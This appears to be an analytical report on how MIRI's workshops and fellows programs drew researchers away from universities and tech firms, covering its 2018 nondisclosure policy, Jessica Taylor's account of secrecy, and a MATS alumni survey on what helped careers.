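| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | June 2017 | UC Berkeley | Doctoral student, on leave |
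| Abram Demski | By November 2017 | USC | Due to finish his doctorate first |

Fallenstein is the hardest to classify. MIRI hired her after she attended four workshops (MIRI 2014), and MIRI's profile of her, *Benya Fallenstein*, lists only a bachelor's degree in mathematics from Vienna. If she was a graduate student at Bristol, she would be a second person who left a university for MIRI before finishing a degree there.

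Benson-Tilsen's case best supports the view that MIRI drew people out of universities. The 2015 fellows program convinced him that he could contribute without more education. According to Foresight Institute's *Tsvi Benson-Tilsen*, he was on leave from Berkeley's doctoral program in logic when he worked at MIRI. However, he waited almost two years before joining full time.

His leave was an exception, as MIRI was willing to wait for people to graduate. Garrabrant received his offer in the summer of 2015 and completed his doctorate before he started, and MIRI (2016) announced that Demski had accepted a fellowship "pending the completion of his PhD". Demski's later arrival suggests that he finished, which would mean at least eight of the 2013 participants have since earned doctorates, rather than seven. In each of these two cases, universities lost a possible postdoc rather than a student.

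MIRI recruited at least as actively from technology companies as from universities. MIRI (2017) announced that Herreshoff and Sam Eisenstat were joining from Google, where Herreshoff had spent five years as a software engineer. Herreshoff had attended the 2013 workshops, so seven participants from that year went on to work at MIRI. Counting from the workshop lists alone gives six, because his last listing, in 2016, still places him at Google. Mihály Bárász, another former Google engineer, also accepted a job, according to MIRI's *final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015). He then postponed his start until 2016, and it is unclear whether he ever started.

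By its own count, MIRI gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from its 2015 fellows program. Garrabrant must be the full-time researcher, and Benson-Tilsen was probably one of the part-time researchers. The program had at least 14 participants, so at most about one in five went to work for MIRI.

In 2015 MIRI also began paying researchers who stayed at other institutions, as "research associates", a role that had been mostly unpaid. Malo Bourgon names seven people who made significant contributions as associates that year, including Ramana Kumar at Cambridge and Stuart Armstrong at Oxford. The paid role let a doctoral student work on MIRI's problems without giving up a degree. But three of the seven (Garrabrant, Demski and Benson-Tilsen) later joined MIRI's staff, so for them it was also a step towards leaving their institutions.

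### Critch's return to Berkeley

Critch moved from MIRI to a research post at CHAI in February 2017. *Andrew J. Critch Resume* (Critch, 2017) lists both jobs at 40 hours a week, so they probably overlapped briefly.

MIRI probably changed what he worked on. His earlier papers were mostly in algebra and statistics. At MIRI he helped write "Logical Induction" and worked on cooperation between computer programs. He spoke at a CHAI research seminar in August 2016 and was working at CHAI six months later.

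It is much less likely that MIRI made him employable at a university, because universities already wanted him when MIRI hired him. The research post he had deferred would have lasted three years, and he had also won a Canadian postdoctoral fellowship worth $80,000. SCAI's *Dr Andrew Critch* says that universities have offered him faculty and research positions in mathematics, mathematical biosciences and philosophy, but it doesn't date the offers.

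CHAI did not exist when Critch joined MIRI. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave Stuart Russell about $5.6 million to start it in 2016. Before then, there were few university jobs for people who wanted to work full time on AI safety, and some of the movement out of universities may have reflected that shortage more than MIRI's appeal.

### A funnel towards MIRI

People who worked at CFAR have described the fellows program as a way to steer promising people towards MIRI. They say that between 2015 and 2018 staff also looked for suitable people at CFAR's ordinary workshops, though recruiting for MIRI was not CFAR's main purpose. Recruiting became more important from 2018, when CFAR and MIRI began running 4.5-day workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. MIRI covered the direct costs and lent researchers to help. One CFAR insider accepted an outsider's guess that CFAR was about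 60% a hiring ground for MIRI over the next few years.

MIRI described the fellows program differently. It acknowledged that the program had helped it find staff, but said the main aim was to teach problem-solving and mathematical intuition and to introduce MIRI's research. Both descriptions can be true, since a course that teaches people MIRI's problems also lets MIRI see who is good at them, but neither includes preparing anyone for a doctorate.

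Most participants went home rather than through the funnel, and the programs seem to have changed their work there less than MIRI wanted. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's review of 2013 that the workshops had led to less independent work than he had hoped. If the workshops had redirected many academic careers, we would expect participants to have begun writing papers on MIRI's research problems at their own universities.

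He made this judgement within about a year of the first long workshop, and academic papers take longer than that. Jan Leike's work on the grain of truth problem, for example, appeared in 2016. But the later record is only a little better. Most of the papers that attendees took into universities had a MIRI employee or associate as a co-author, which suggests that contact with particular people mattered more than exposure to the problems.

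Muehlhauser had seen a meeting lead to independent work before. Much of the recent progress in decision theory had come from the mailing list that followed MIRI's 2010 meeting on the subject, mostly from people outside MIRI. They kept writing to each other for years, whereas most of the 2013 participants attended only one workshop.

### Research that stayed private

In November 2018 MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, for which Soares (2018) gave several reasons in *2018 update our new research directions*. MIRI would keep most new results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety.

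He thought that time was short and that explaining unfinished ideas would take a lot of it for little benefit. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electricity and magnetism but could not express it mathematically. Most scientists could safely wait until James Clerk Maxwell had turned Faraday's ideas into a few equations.

Soares also worried that work on safety might help people build more powerful AI. Some ideas carry no such risk. Interval arithmetic, for instance, replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be but doesn't make any computer faster. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of methods that can recognise a cat in a photograph, though it cannot do so by itself. MIRI could not easily tell in advance which ideas carried the risk. Its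 researchers had noticed themselves avoiding whole areas of thought for this reason, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get useful criticism from outside and persuade donors. Other researchers would also lose the benefit of MIRI's ideas. He did not list the effect on MIRI researchers' publication records.

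MIRI's policy of keeping research private could seriously hurt anyone who hoped to return to a university. A researcher on a private project would have no papers from it to show a hiring committee, and an outside professor could not write a letter about work they had never seen. A doctoral student on leave could not use the work in a dissertation, which examiners must be able to read. Publishing the research later would probably not have made up for the gap, because MIRI's leaders concluded in 2020 that the research had largely failed. These are inferences from how universities hire, and there is no documented case of someone losing a university job because of the policy.

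Several groups were less exposed:

- Staff who worked on embedded agency could still publish some of their results, because the policy covered most of MIRI's research but not all of it.
- The 2019 summer fellows spent a day publishing their ideas online, nine months after the announcement.
- Many of the new recruits were engineers who had no need of academic papers. Soares told applicants that they needed neither a doctorate nor research experience, and MIRI's research hires around that time included Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer in the language Haskell (MIRI, 2019).

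Publishing had not been easy before the policy either. Soares complained that AI had no journal or conference for results whose main value was making their authors less confused. He apologised for explaining this badly in his own papers.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought it useful for one organisation to try such a policy, if only so that others could learn from the consequences.

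Taylor's account suggests that secrecy had affected research at MIRI well before the announcement. She worked there from 2015 to 2017 and says she did some of her best research then, but she also recalls managers telling researchers not to ask each other about their projects. Researchers were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. She says people discouraged her from publishing a blog post about when advanced AI might arrive. In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she adds that MIRI kept some mathematics about extortion and binding commitments secret, and that it seemed to value secrecy above a decent pace of research.

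If Taylor's description is right, the rules made it harder for young researchers to talk with colleagues who understood the same problems, which was one of the main benefits MIRI could offer them. Soares replied that he believed she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood some of their conversations. His main example concerned what he had said about plans for using advanced AI, not the rules on discussing research. Taylor still wrote that she was not sad to have chosen MIRI over Google or academia, and that she had no reason to think either would have been better for her career.

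### What MATS learned from its alumni

MIRI does not seem to have surveyed its participants about their later careers. MATS, a newer fellowship that pairs people with experienced AI safety researchers, did so in 2025 and received 123 replies. MATS (2026) lists the main ways alumni thought the program had helped them.

| How MATS helped | Number of alumni |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
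| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

MATS concludes that connections and credentials mattered most and that alumni mentioned skills less often. Skills were the most mentioned single category, so the numbers support this conclusion only if one combines résumés, connections and references, which account for 75 of the 126 mentions.

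MIRI's fellows program let participants meet collaborators, as Joar Skalse did, but it was less useful as a credential, particularly with universities. Few of MIRI's staff could have written letters that carried weight with an admissions committee, and some mainstream researchers were wary of any association with the institute. If MATS alumni are right about what helped them, MIRI's programs probably benefited participants more through contacts than through reputation.

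The survey cannot show that MATS caused its alumni's success. Replying was voluntary, and MATS warns that the answers come disproportionately from engaged and successful alumni. The respondents' explanations are also their own opinions. Of the 106 respondents in the survey's table of outcomes, about 64% reported a publication after the program and a third reported a paper at a leading conference, but nobody knows how many would have published anyway. The table does not record doctorates or faculty posts.

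Selection is an even bigger problem for MATS than it was for MIRI. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 program, and about 120 (5.5%) received offers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications had grown about twentyfold in three years and that admission was nearly as competitive as at Harvard. People selected this way would often do well without the fellowship.

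However, MATS could now run a better test. Mentors rank their applicants, make offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff for an offer are probably very similar, so MATS could follow both groups for several years and compare their careers. MIRI had to turn away most of its applicants in 2018 and could have started the same comparison then.
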